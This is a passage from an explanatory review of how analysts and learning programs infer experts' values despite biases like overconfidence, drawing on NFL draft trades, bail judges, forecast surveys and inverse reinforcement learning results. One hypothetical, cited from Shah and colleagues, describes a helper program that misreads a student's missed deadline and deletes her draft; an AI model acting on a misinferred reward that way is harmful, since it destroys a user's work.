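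*More Than Irrational* (2025) models mistaken beliefs as the result of limited memory. The simulated person forgets what she has seen, forms a false picture of her surroundings, and acts sensibly on it. The program estimated how quickly she forgets from fewer than 100 of her steps, while also tracking her beliefs at each moment. The same approach might work for overconfidence, since K, like the rate of forgetting, is a single number that affects many decisions.

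### When a known bias helps the learner

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that a biased expert can be easier to learn from than a rational one, provided the learner knows the bias exactly. They started from the standard equation for the value of a situation, which adds the expected reward of the best available action to the discounted value of what follows. They then changed one part of the equation at a time to represent different biases, two of which resemble overconfidence.

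The first is the illusion of control, which raises the true probability of every outcome to the power n and rescales the results to add up to 1. With n at 2, an 80% chance feels like 94%. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) simulates someone with a similar illusion, who passes up a safe nearby reward for a bigger one beyond a field of lava because she underestimates her chance of slipping. This resembles giving up two solid picks for one early one. But the formula makes likely outcomes seem likelier and unlikely ones less likely. If an early pick has a 20% chance of becoming a star and is otherwise a bust, a team with n at 2 would see only a 6% chance of a star and offer too little for the pick.

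The second is optimism, which multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(ω × its value). If a star is worth 1, a bust is worth 0 and ω is 1, the team treats a 20% chance of a star as 40%. This does make the team overpay, but an optimistic team would overrate every uncertain prospect, including those with poor grades, whom an overconfident scout underrates. Neither formula describes someone who puts too much weight on a scouting report.

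Chan and colleagues simulated people with these and other biases in 20 small random environments. The learner knew the bias exactly and had to work out which of 64 possible rewards a person had. They used simulations because nobody knows the true rewards of real people, so the learner's answers couldn't be checked. After 30 steps of behaviour, every bias except a distorted sense of gains and losses was more informative than perfect rationality at some strength. The most informative setting was optimism at an ω of about 3.2, followed by the illusion of control at n = 0.1, which makes an 80% chance feel like 53%. That second setting is the opposite of overconfidence, so the result doesn't show that overconfident experts are especially easy to learn from.

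Biased people's choices can reveal more about what they want, because their behaviour may vary more with what they want. In a driving simulation, a car that planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whether or not its reward favoured speed, so the learner found out almost nothing about which of four rewards the car had. A car that planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake when its reward favoured speed enough, and otherwise merged normally. With this car, the learner's probability for the true reward typically rose from 25% to about 50%.

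Even random noise in someone's choices can help show how strong her preferences are. If she always takes the better of two options, her choices show which she prefers but not by how much. If she chooses noisily, with a β of 1, she takes the better option 52% of the time when it's ahead by 0.1 units and 98% of the time when it's ahead by 4, so the frequency of her choices reflects the size of the gap. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) reports the related result that people's preferences are easier to identify when they face more uncertain decisions. Every team wants a player who is certain to be a star, so choosing him shows little about how a team weighs one kind of mistake against another.

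Overconfidence can have the same effect in the simple draft model. Suppose each team's price includes random noise unrelated to the scouts. A change in w moves the price twice as far when K is 0.5 as when it is 0.25. A learner who knows K therefore needs only a quarter as many prices from the overconfident team to estimate w equally well.

The benefit depends on knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues' learner treated biased people as merely noisy, it often did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. In many cases, assuming the right kind of bias at the wrong strength was still better than assuming noise. In the draft example, assuming any K between 0.25 and 1 gives an answer within a factor of two of the truth, which is no worse than assuming the team is calibrated. But if a team is calibrated, assuming a K of 0.5 would halve the inferred value of quality.

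## Collecting data that separate beliefs from values

When a learner has to guess how overconfident a team is, the guess can easily double or halve the value it infers. The learner needs evidence beyond the trades themselves, and the easiest way to get some is to ask the people who make the trades what they expect to happen.

### Asking for forecasts

The two teams from the earlier example answer every trade offer in the same way. One knows that an early pick has a 20% chance of becoming a star and values a star at 9 units, while the other thinks the chance is 40% and values a star at 4.5. Multiplying chance by value gives 1.8 units for both. If each team also states its estimate of the chance, dividing 1.8 by that estimate gives the value it places on a star.

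In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) argues that economists should routinely collect such answers. Economists usually assume that people know the true odds, which leaves only preferences to infer. Manski finds this assumption implausible because people trying to learn the odds face the same shortage of evidence as the economists who study them.

One of Manski's examples is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money, say $10, and the other accepts or refuses. If the other refuses, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that proposers care about fairness. But a selfish proposer might also offer half because he fears a refusal. Suppose he thinks an offer of $3 has a 43% chance of being accepted and an offer of $5 is certain to be. He would keep $7 if the $3 offer were accepted, so he would expect to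 make about $3 on average from that offer, compared with $5 from offering half.

Manski combines two goals with three sets of beliefs to get six types of proposer, four of whom offer exactly half. Asking about beliefs identifies the goals of some of these four. If a proposer offers half but thinks that even a tiny offer would be accepted half the time, he must care about fairness, because a selfish person with those beliefs would offer $2.50. But with the beliefs in the previous paragraph, selfish and fair proposers both offer $5. Even a complete and honest statement of those beliefs doesn't reveal the proposer's goal, and identifying it requires observing a different choice.

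Economists have used stated expectations in this way to study saving. Someone who saves a lot may be patient, or she may expect a small state pension. Koşar and O'Dea (2022), in *Expectations Data in Structural Microeconomic Models*, explain that without data on what people expect, economists need stronger assumptions to separate these explanations. American interviewers therefore ask people how large they expect their Social Security payments to be. Koşar and O'Dea warn that such answers don't explain how people form their expectations. If a football team hires new scouts or the league changes its rules, last year's forecasts may no longer describe what the team believes.

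### Careless and strategic answers

Manski reports that people give probabilities as readily as they answer other survey questions and use the whole scale, although sceptics used to say they would refuse or would only ever answer 0, 50 or 100. They usually round to the nearest 5%, but near 0 and 100 they often use single percentage points. Rounding matters a good deal for rare stars, because if a scout believes the chance is 2% and says 5%, the learner will infer a value for stars that is 60% too low.

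An answer of 50% is also ambiguous, since it can mean an even chance or "I have no idea". Manski suggests letting people give a range, so that someone with no idea can say "0 to 100".

Scouts may also have reasons to mislead. Suppose a scout wants the team to draft a certain player and says the player has a 40% chance of becoming a star when he believes it is 20%. If the general manager knows the scout's habits and halves the figure, the team's trades will reflect the true odds. A learner that uses the 40% as the team's belief will infer that the team is overconfident and values stars half as much as it really does.

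One remedy is to pay for accuracy. In a common scheme, the forecaster states a probability q and pays a penalty of (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't, in units of, say, $1,000. If the scout believes the chance is 20%, saying so costs him $160 on average, while saying 40% costs him $200. An honest answer minimizes his expected penalty, but he'll still exaggerate to 40% if getting his player drafted is worth more to him than the extra $40.

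Manski points out that such schemes assume people care only about their average payment. A scout who dislikes risk will move his answer towards 50%, where the penalty is the same whatever happens. He will therefore overstate the chance of something as rare as stardom.

The answers also have to match what people believe, which nobody can observe. One partial check is to compare the answers with events. In a 1994 survey that Manski describes, working men put their chance of losing their job in the next year at 15% on average, and 18% of a new sample a year later reported a spell without work. They put the chance of a burglary at 16%, but only 5% reported one. In another survey, American 15- and 16-year-olds put their chance of dying before age 20 at 20% on average, when the historical rate was 0.4%. Perhaps they were that pessimistic, or perhaps some said "10%" to mean "it could happen". Answers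 about rare events, including those in the dispute over stars, may therefore need the most checking.

### Comparing forecasts with results

Results cost more to collect than forecasts, mainly because a career takes years. With enough of them, an analyst can fit a straight line:

result = a + b × forecast

If the slope b is 1, players whose forecasts differ by 10 points also differ by 10 points in their average results. A slope below 1 means the forecasts are too extreme. In the earlier scouting example, the overconfident team forecast 82 points for one player and 54 for another, but players like them average 70 and 52.5. The slope is 17.5/28, or 0.625, and its inverse, 1.6, is the factor by which that team overpaid.

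The slope also separates overconfidence from general optimism. If every forecast is 5 points too high, the slope b is still 1 and the intercept a is −5. The slope equals k/K, where k is the right evidence weight from the previous section and K is the one the team uses.

To check scouts' forecasts of stardom, the analyst can group them by probability and count how many players in each group became stars. If 40% of the players given a 40% chance became stars, those forecasts were calibrated.

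The forecasts must be the ones the team acted on. Errors in copying them down will flatten the line even if the forecasts themselves were perfect. Suppose the real forecasts have a variance of 4 and the copying errors add a variance of 1. The slope will be 4/5, or 0.8, and the team will look overconfident. Random variation in the players' results doesn't flatten the line, though it makes the slope less certain.

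Outcomes can also be correlated. Manski notes that comparisons between forecasts and events usually assume that one person's outcome doesn't depend on another's. If a rule change makes passing easier, a whole draft class of quarterbacks may do better than forecast, so ten quarterbacks from one draft provide less evidence than ten from different drafts.

### Missing results

In many fields, nobody sees what would have happened under the other choice. An employer learns how well the people it hired perform, but not how the rejected applicants would have done. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes it as having to evaluate a new system with data collected under the system it is meant to improve.

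Selective labels can make a good forecaster look overconfident. Suppose 70 of 100 applicants with high test scores would do well in a job, and so would 30 of 100 with low scores. A manager hires all the high scorers but only the 40 low scorers who interview best, and 24 of those 40 do well. Among the people hired, the success rates are 70% and 60%. An analyst who sees only the people hired will think that high scorers are just 10 percentage points more likely to do well, and that a manager who puts the difference at 40 points has far too much faith in the test, even though 40 is correct for the full group of applicants.

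The draft mostly avoids this problem because players whom one team passes over usually play for another. Massey and Thaler note that sport is one of the few fields where employers can easily follow the people they didn't hire, and that academia may be another. A team can therefore check its forecasts for hundreds of players it never drafted.

But the players don't all get the same chance to develop. The worst teams pick first, and if they are also worse at developing players, early picks will disappoint even when the forecasts were right. Suppose scouts correctly expect one player to be 2 units better than another at an average team. The better player goes to a weak team that lowers his performance by half a unit, and the other goes to a strong team that raises his by half a unit. The gap shrinks to 1 unit and the slope is 0.5, so the scouts look badly overconfident.

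Playing time can cause the opposite error. If coaches play early picks more because the team gave up so much to get them, counting games started will make the forecasts look more accurate than they were. Comparing players on the same team helps with the first problem. Measuring performance per play helps with the second, but it leaves out players who never play.

### Comparing judges who see similar cases

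When results are missing, researchers can sometimes infer part of what is missing by comparing people who make different choices about similar cases. This takes a lot of data and a process that happens to give similar cases to different people. Bail hearings in New York City provide both. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and is supposed to consider only the risk that the defendant won't return to court. If the judge jails the defendant, nobody finds out whether he would have returned. But courts assign judges to cases more or less at random within each courtroom and shift, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants.

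A lenient judge's decisions can help limit estimates of how many defendants jailed by a stricter judge would have failed to return to court, which nobody observes. Suppose each judge sees 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 950, of whom 50 fail to return. The other 50 might all have failed too, so at most 100 of any such 1,000 would fail if all were released. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 40 fail. Therefore, at most 60 of the 200 she jailed, or 30%, would have failed.

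Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used the random assignment of judges to help compare the judges' decisions with those of a program that predicts defendants' behaviour. In one simulation, following the program's predictions cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

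Two other goals the judges might have had, preventing violent crime and avoiding racial disparities, can't easily explain their decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues found that every category of crime, including violent crime, could fall while racial disparities also shrank.

Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, developed a test that applies to one judge at a time, which allows judges to differ more. Kleinberg and colleagues pooled the judges' decisions. Rambachan pointed out in the 2022 version of the paper that pooling assumes the judges all have the same preferences and equally good private information.

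The test assumes a judge who accurately estimates each defendant's risk of failing to return, notices things in court that nobody writes down, and jails everyone whose risk is above some personal limit. Everyone released is then at or below the limit and everyone jailed is at or above it, so the people released from one group can't fail to return more often, on average, than the people jailed from another would have. The judge's private information affects who falls on each side of the limit, but it can't reverse this order.

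Suppose the 1,000 defendants in the example are a low-risk group, so that at most 30% of those the strict judge jailed would have failed to return. If 40% of the people she released from a high-risk group failed to return, she has ranked the two groups wrongly. She could have jailed some of the high-risk group in place of some of the low-risk group and had fewer failures with the same number in jail.

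This conclusion assumes that the characteristics that distinguish the two groups, such as earlier missed court dates, matter to her only as signs of risk. If she might also be more lenient towards young defendants, the test has to compare defendants of similar age. Rambachan proves that if every recorded characteristic could affect a judge's sympathies, the test would generally find no mistakes, because sympathy could explain any pattern. The same is true if there are no limits on what the missing results could be.

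Rambachan applied the test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases between 2008 and 2013, each with at least 5,000. A program trained on other judges' cases sorted defendants into ten levels of risk. When the test allowed for any preference based on race and age, at least 20% of the judges made systematic prediction mistakes. The figure was 24% when it allowed for race alone and 32% when it allowed for race and whether the charge was a felony. These are minimum estimates, and a judge who passes may still make mistakes the test can't detect. The 2024 article also reports that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct.

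These judges made the opposite mistake to overconfident scouts, acting as if the riskiest and safest defendants differed less than they did. Perhaps they paid too little attention to defendants' records. They may also have put too much weight on what they saw in court, but the study doesn't test that.

The test can detect errors in how a judge compares the risks of two groups, but it doesn't show the judge's exact beliefs. Suppose the true risks are 80% and 20%. A judge who thinks they are 67% and 33% gets the same score for underreaction as one who thinks they are 75% and 43%. The second judge thinks both groups are riskier than the first judge does, but a judge who shared the first judge's beliefs and was stricter would make the same choices. So the problem of separating probability from utility remains for the overall level of risk.

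Analysts studying the draft wouldn't need random assignment, because they can see how the passed-over players turned out. They would still need a trait that teams value only as a sign of quality, such as sprint time. Suppose a team keeps choosing fast players over equally expensive ones at the same position with better college records. If the players it passes over are better on average and also more likely to become stars, the team is making a mistake whether it wants better players on average or a better chance of getting a star.

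But a team that gives all its evidence twice the right weight still ranks its prospects correctly, so it would pass this test. Its mistake appears only when it takes a prospect over a better veteran, and a team that wants stars could defend that choice if the veteran has no chance of becoming a star. Rambachan's method can detect teams that use evidence inconsistently, but it can't settle the dispute over draft prices.

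### Information that nobody recorded

An expert can also look mistaken because the analyst has less information than the expert. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical in which doctors give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If a quarter of patients have low blood pressure but nobody records it, an analyst using ordinary IRL may conclude that B is better and that doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time.

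Benac and colleagues' method first finds the reward that best explains the recorded choices. It then keeps that reward fixed and looks for the smallest extra adjustments for each individual patient that would make the doctors' choices look close to optimal. If the doctors were choosing well, large adjustments mean they must have known a lot that isn't in the data. Benac and colleagues tested the method on simulated navigation tasks, a cancer treatment simulator and intensive care records.

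The method assumes that the experts choose nearly optimally, so it can't test whether they do. In a dispute over the NFL draft, it could still estimate how much private information the teams' defenders must claim the teams had. If they must claim a lot, the players whom teams traded up for should have done unusually well, but Massey and Thaler found no sign that they did.

### Choices with known odds

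An analyst can learn what experts value by giving them choices in which the odds are known. Suppose a general manager must choose between a solid player who is certain to be worth 1 unit and a player who has a 15% chance of being a star and is otherwise worth nothing. He should take the gamble if he values a star at 9 units, since it is then worth 1.35, and refuse it if he values a star at 4.5, since it is then worth about 0.68. By varying the chance, the analyst can find the point at which he changes his mind, which would be about 11% if he values a star at 9 units and 22% if he values one at 4.5. This method takes more of the experts' time than asking for forecasts, and they have to take hypothetical choices seriously.

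The manager has to accept the stated odds, and an overconfident one may not. He may think that 15% is the chance for ordinary teams and that his own scouts can do better. To prevent this, the analyst can say that a lottery will decide how the player turns out, so scouting can't help.

The manager must also want the same things in the exercise as he does on draft day. Manski warns that people's answers to imaginary choices can differ from what they do later, because the descriptions leave out things they would know when making the real choice. He suggests asking people how likely they would be to choose each option, so that they can express their uncertainty about what was left out.

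Asking about players whose careers are over also removes the uncertainty. The analyst could ask how many seasons from an ordinary starter the manager would trade for one of Andrew Luck's best seasons. The manager doesn't have to forecast anything, so overconfidence about prospects can't affect the answer. Memories of a famous player might affect it, so it would be better to describe the season without naming him.

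A related approach is to give experts tasks with a known reward, such as a forecasting contest with prizes. A persistent error in such a task is more likely to come from a mistaken belief than from an unusual goal, though a contestant might still care more about making an impressive, unlikely prediction than about winning the prize.

### Choosing what to ask

Experts have limited patience, so it helps to choose questions carefully. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies a robot that learns to carry a coffee cup by watching people do it. If people sometimes pass close to a laptop and sometimes keep their distance, the robot can't tell whether they don't care about the laptop or were too busy keeping the cup upright.

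One robot-learning program looks at how much each feature varies between demonstrations. People who are paying attention to a feature tend to keep it steady, so wide variation suggests that they neglected it or didn't care about it. The program compares the variation with simulations to decide whether it is wide, and uses a language model to help it ignore features that are irrelevant to the task. The robot then says which feature it is unsure how to handle, such as the distance to a laptop, and asks for more demonstrations that take it into account. In simulations and in a study with a real robot arm, these requests helped the robot learn people's goals better than random requests did.

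In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues have a robot ask people to compare two movements, which is easier than giving another demonstration. The robot keeps what it learned about the features people showed clearly and discards its conclusions about the ones they neglected. It then picks the comparison whose answer should reduce its uncertainty the most. In simulations with few questions, this method did up to 30.8% better than the standard way of choosing comparisons.

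These methods are designed to detect inattention and could easily miss overconfidence. Scouts who overrate fast players every year are very consistent, so the program would treat their judgments about speed as reliable and select questions about something else.

Asking where the learner is uncertain still works if the learner considers the right explanations. Suppose it gives equal odds to the two teams from the start of this section, the one that knows the odds and the one that doubles them. The learner would learn nothing from another question about trading real picks, because both teams would give the same answer. The choice with a 15% chance of a star is much more informative. Under the noisy-choice formula with β at 5, the first team takes the gamble 85% of the time and the second 16%. If the team being asked takes it, the learner's probability that the team knows the odds and loves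 stars rises from 50% to 84%. A second independent answer of the same kind raises it to 96%.

### A protocol for a draft room

A team could combine these methods to find out why it trades up. An analyst who has no say in the picks would run the study.

1. A few weeks before the draft, the general manager and each scout privately forecast the careers of the same 100 prospects. For each player, they give the chance that after five years he will be a regular starter, a Pro Bowl player or one of the best in the league. They assume that he joins an average team, and the questions don't hint at which players the team plans to take.
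2. On another day, the general manager and the owner each answer a series of choices with known odds, like the one above. The points at which they change their minds show how much each of them values a star.
3. During the draft, the analyst writes down every trade offer, including the ones the team refuses, along with the general manager's latest forecasts for the players involved. Public records include only the trades that went through.
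4. For the next five seasons, the analyst follows all 100 players, whoever drafted them, and compares their results with the forecasts, allowing for team and playing time.
5. The analyst then works out the value of each trade twice, once with the general manager's forecasts and once with forecasts corrected in the light of the results. Both calculations use his own value for a star.

Suppose he refuses two later picks for an early one, as in the earlier example. He gives the early pick a 40% chance of becoming a star and each later pick 16%, and according to his answers in step 2, he values a star at 4.5 units. By his own forecasts, keeping the pick is worth 2.2 units and trading it is worth 2.14. If the results show that the true chances were 20% and 8%, keeping it was worth 1.3 units and trading it was worth 1.42, so he kept it because he was overconfident. Keeping it would have been the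 better choice if he had known the true odds and valued a star at 9 units.

| Forecasts of stardom | His value for a star | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Too high | Too low to justify the choice at the true odds | Overconfidence |
| Accurate | High enough to justify it | A taste for stars |
| Too high | High enough to justify it | Both are present, but he would have made the same choice without the overconfidence |
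| Accurate | Too low to justify it | Something else, such as fear for his job or reliance on The Chart |

The owner's answers help with the second and third rows. If the owner values stars much less than the general manager does, the taste for stars is the manager's own and may not be the team's goal.

Suppose the general manager gives ten prospects a year a 40% chance of stardom, and the true chance is 20%. After five drafts, he would expect 20 stars and get about 10. If his forecasts were right, the chance of seeing so few would be less than 1%. The team would need another five seasons to judge the last class, so the study would take about ten years. If the team could follow only its own first-round picks, at about one a year, collecting 50 forecasts would take half a century. Adding other teams' forecasts wouldn't help much, because 32 teams forecasting the same ten players would still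 have only ten outcomes to check. A team that has kept written probabilities from old drafts could check those now.

Even ten years wouldn't be enough for the rarest stars. Only eight established quarterbacks met Brill and Wyner's threshold, so a team might wait decades to learn whether its 2% forecasts should have been 1%. The choices with known odds would be more useful for these players, since they can show within an afternoon whether a general manager values such a player as highly as draft prices imply.

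## Assuming the bias or learning it, and the cost of error

An analyst who has to fit a model this year can't wait for a ten-year study of forecasts. One option is to assume a specific bias, such as an evidence weight K of 0.5, but the inferred values will be wrong if that assumption is wrong. Another is to train a neural network to learn how the experts turn goals into choices, without specifying a bias in advance.

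Assuming the wrong kind of bias can do harm. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because she misjudged how long the work would take. A model that instead attributes the missed deadline to temptation might infer that she enjoys long nights of writing, and a program meant to help her might then delete her draft so that she can write it again.

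Learning the bias avoids having to guess it, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that choices alone don't determine the planner. The network needs some other assumption to start learning.

### Learning the planner

Shah and colleagues tested two such assumptions on simulated experts. Each expert moved around a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties, and a move sometimes took the expert sideways instead of in the chosen direction. The planner was a neural network that takes a map and a reward and gives the probability of each move from each square. When the rewards are known, training adjusts the network until its predicted moves match the expert's. Once the network is trained, the same procedure can adjust the rewards instead.

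Their first method used 7,000 examples with known rewards to train the network, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. The second used no known rewards. It trained the network to imitate simulated perfect planners, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the experts' choices. Starting from a perfect planner amounts to assuming that the experts are nearly rational.

There were six kinds of expert: a perfect planner, two that could be tempted by nearby rewards, one that looked only a few steps ahead, one that was overconfident and one that was underconfident. Each also had a noisy version. The overconfident expert overestimated the probability of each move's most likely result, so it took short, risky routes past the penalties. The table shows what share of the best possible reward a perfect planner would earn by following the inferred reward.

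| Method | All 12 experts | Overconfident | Overconfident and noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect planning | 67.0% | 87.5% | 7.0% |
| Network that assumes noisy rationality | 79.7% | 70.7% | 84.1% |
| Planner learned with some known rewards | 89.5% | 82.1% | 79.2% |
| Planner learned without known rewards | 86.4% | 86.7% | 86.3% |
| Exact calculation that assumes perfect planning | 71.9% | 97.5% | 8.7% |

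On average, learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions. But a neural network only approximates planning, and the approximation loses reward. When the expert was a perfect planner, the exact calculation recovered 98.1% of the reward, while Shah and colleagues report 86.9% and 86.2% for the two learned planners. Their full results list 86.2% for a variant of the second method and 88.5% for the method itself. They conclude that the loss from approximation is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias.

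That holds for the six experts without noise, where the exact calculation averaged 96% and the planner learned with known rewards averaged 87%. For the six noisy experts the order reverses, with the exact calculation at 48% and the learned planner at 92%, because the exact calculation didn't properly account for noise. An exact calculation that did might have beaten everything else, but the results don't include one.

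Learning the bias helped little when the expert was overconfident. When there was no noise, the network that assumed perfect planning did at least as well. Shah and colleagues suggest that an expert who ends up on the best square shows where it is, whatever route it took. Their simulated overconfidence mostly changed the route. In the draft, overconfidence changes which pick looks best, so assuming perfect planning would be much less safe.

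In the most worrying result, a version of the second method that didn't start from a perfect planner recovered only 2.6% of the reward but predicted the overconfident expert's moves fairly well. When the walls moved and the rewards stayed in place, it got 72.8% of the moves right. The version that started from a perfect planner got 63.7% right, and the exact calculation, which recovered nearly all of the reward, got only 25.9%. So an analyst can't pick the right explanation of draft trades by checking which model best predicts next year's trades.

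### Going straight from behaviour to reward

Schwarzer and colleagues' method, which skips the planner, recovered nearly all of the reward for every kind of expert on the same grids when given 5,000 examples with known rewards. The experts' behaviour therefore contained enough information, and most of the loss in the earlier experiment probably came from the network's poor planning.

They also tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target or pick up an object and place it somewhere. The training data covered 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 situations labelled with their true reward. In one test, the demonstrator only reached towards the place where the object should go and never picked it up. A robot trained on the inferred reward still closed 82% of the distance to the goal, compared with 90% for a robot trained on the true reward. Programs that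 copied the demonstrator got no closer.

The method needs a lot of data, especially for hard tasks. With 80 tasks, 100 labelled situations per task and misleading demonstrations, robots closed 50% of the distance when they only had to reach a target, but 2% when they had to move an object. When the labelled situations didn't cover everywhere the robot later went, the inferred reward sometimes had false peaks, and the robot headed for them.

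Nobody knows for certain what any NFL team wants. An analyst could simulate thousands of teams with known goals, but would have to guess how overconfident to make them, and learning the bias was supposed to avoid that guess.

Even unlimited data wouldn't distinguish two teams that behave identically. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, under certain technical conditions, the network's prediction approaches the average of all the rewards that could have produced the behaviour, weighted by how common each is in the training data. Suppose half the teams with a certain trading record know the odds and value a star at 9 units, and the other half double the odds and value a star at 4.5. The network will predict 6.75, which is wrong for every team.

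### When a small error stays small

Any model of the experts will be somewhat wrong, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues proved one discouraging result and one encouraging result about this.

The discouraging result applies when people choose from a continuous range, such as prices. For any model the learner uses and any choices it has recorded, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts and would most likely make the recorded choices, but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. The error can exceed 70% of the largest possible error.

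Such a person has to be very odd. One example would be a general manager who cares little for stars but makes one bid in a thousand exactly $2 million. His other bids follow the model and spread over millions of possible amounts, so $2 million is still his most likely single bid. If the data contained only those bids, a learner that didn't account for the habit would infer that he loves stars. But the chance of even three such bids in a row is one in a billion. Hong and colleagues point out that their proof depends on quirks at exactly the recorded choices, which they consider unlikely in practice.

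The encouraging result limits the average error:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence between the true and assumed behaviour

The divergence here is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The constant c measures how sharply the fit worsens as the reward moves away from its best value, so it is large when choices provide a lot of information about the reward.

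In the earlier draft model, the team values a unit of quality at $1 million but pays an extra $2 million for a prospect graded 4, where the learner's model predicts $1 million. Suppose prices are also normally distributed with a standard deviation of $1 million. The divergence is then the squared gap between the two prices divided by twice the variance, or 0.5, and c is 1. The squared error is therefore at most 1, so the learner can be off by up to $1 million, and it is off by exactly that much because it infers that the team values a unit of quality at $2 million. If the team's evidence weight were 0.3 instead of 0.5, the divergence would be 0.02 and the learner would infer $1.2 million. A small bias causes a small error in this example, but the team's bias is large because it doubles the evidence weight.

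The limit requires the fit to have a single peak, so once changing the reward in one direction makes an option less attractive, changing it further never makes the option more attractive again. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem where this condition fails, but the reward error still shrank with the model error in all their simulations. They also recorded ten people playing a lunar landing game, trained a program to imitate them, and treated the program as the true human. As the learner's model moved from near-perfect play towards this imitation, its estimate of where the player wanted to land steadily improved. The learner had to infer only the landing spot, which is far simpler than inferring everything a football team wants.

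### When a small error grows

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines which mistakes the standard models can tolerate with unlimited data. It covers models that assume perfect choice, noisy choice, and a variant of noisy choice in which the expert values randomness for its own sake. A learner that assumes perfect choice tolerates no mistakes. If a learner using either noisy model assumes the wrong noise level, the reward it learns still correctly ranks every possible way of behaving.

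The noisy-choice model also gives a weaker guarantee. If the expert is always most likely to take the best action, the best behaviour under the learned reward will also be the best under the true reward, no matter how the expert's mistakes are spread over the other actions. An overconfident team can fail this condition, as the team in the first example did by trading up 88% of the time when the trade lost value.

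None of the three models is robust to a mistake about the odds the expert has in mind, or about how much the expert discounts the future. In 2022, Skalse and Abate presumed that nearly correct odds would lead to a nearly correct reward, but in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) they proved that the learned reward can be almost unrelated to the true one, however small the mistake.

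To see how, imagine a general manager for whom a star is worth 79 units and a bust is worth −21, because a bust might get him fired. He thinks a certain pick has a 21% chance of becoming a star, so on average it is worth

0.21 × 79 − 0.79 × 21 = 0

and he doesn't care whether he gets it. The true chance is 20%, and the learner assumes he knows that. It therefore looks for values that average zero at 20%, such as 80 and −20, or 0 and 0. But at 20%, his real values average −1, so the pick is bad for him and the learner thinks it is harmless. Now multiply his real values by 100. He is still indifferent and the learner can still infer the same values as before, but the pick now costs him 100 units on average. An error of one percentage point can hide a loss of any size.

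Discounting works the same way, with a large loss this year and a large gain next year in place of the bust and the star. This is a problem for anyone who uses trades of future picks, because the 136% annual discount rate in those trades seems to come from a rule of thumb.

The example works only if both values can be anything. If the learner already knows that a bust is worth 0, the same error in the odds changes the inferred value of a star by only 5%. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that limiting the possible rewards can remove such cases, as long as the true reward stays within the limits. They also object to several of Hong and colleagues' assumptions, including that a single reward fits the data best, which is rarely true, and that error can be measured by the distance between two rewards' numbers. Values of 0.01 and −0.01 are very close, but a program that follows one will do the opposite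 of a program that follows the other.

The two sets of results are compatible. The learner's error stays in proportion to its mistake about the expert when there is one unknown number and a sensible formula, but it may not when the reward can take any form. This is a good reason to fit draft trades with a simple reward that has a few meaningful numbers, even though a flexible one would fit better.

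### Keeping every reward that fits

A learner can also assume a limit on how far experts fall short of the best possible result, without assuming how they err. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) set this limit separately for each expert, as an allowance ε (epsilon). The learner keeps every reward under which all the experts stay within their allowances.

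Take the team that refused two later picks for an early one, then accepted when the other side added a late pick. With a solid player worth 1 unit and a star worth v, the refusal cost the team 0.30 − 0.04v at the true odds, and the acceptance cost it 0.04v − 0.40. Requiring both to be at most ε gives a range for v:

(0.30 − ε) / 0.04 ≤ v ≤ (0.40 + ε) / 0.04

| Allowance ε | Possible values of a star |
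|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 to 10 |
| 0.05 | 6.25 to 11.25 |
| 0.12 | 4.5 to 13 |

The range includes an overconfident team's true value of 4.5 units per star only if the allowance is at least 0.12. The analyst can't work out the allowance from past results, because what a team lost by refusing the trade depends on how much it values stars.

More experts help if they make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues simulated a grid with 20 shortcuts and experts who each knew only one of them. Under the inferred reward, the truly optimal behaviour fell short by 0.389 with one expert and by 0.043 with 20. With a standard method that assumes noisy choice, the shortfall barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. The result was similar for a small language model learning to use arithmetic tools from five demonstrators who each knew one tool. The trained model preferred the correct answer to a nearly correct one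 75% of the time, compared with an average of 32% for the standard method.

Football teams may not differ in this way. If all 32 teams double the odds of stardom and give the same two answers, the range for v is as wide as with one team.

### Taking the reward somewhere new

People often learn a reward so that they can use it where the experts have never worked. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how to choose the settings in which an expert gives demonstrations. In simulations, choosing well cut the number of demonstrations needed by up to a factor of five. But when the expert is mistaken, their limit on the loss in a new setting has two parts:

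loss ≲ (a term that shrinks as demonstrations accumulate) + (the expert's own loss)

The second part is a bias that remains however many demonstrations the learner collects. At best, the learned reward does about as well as the expert.

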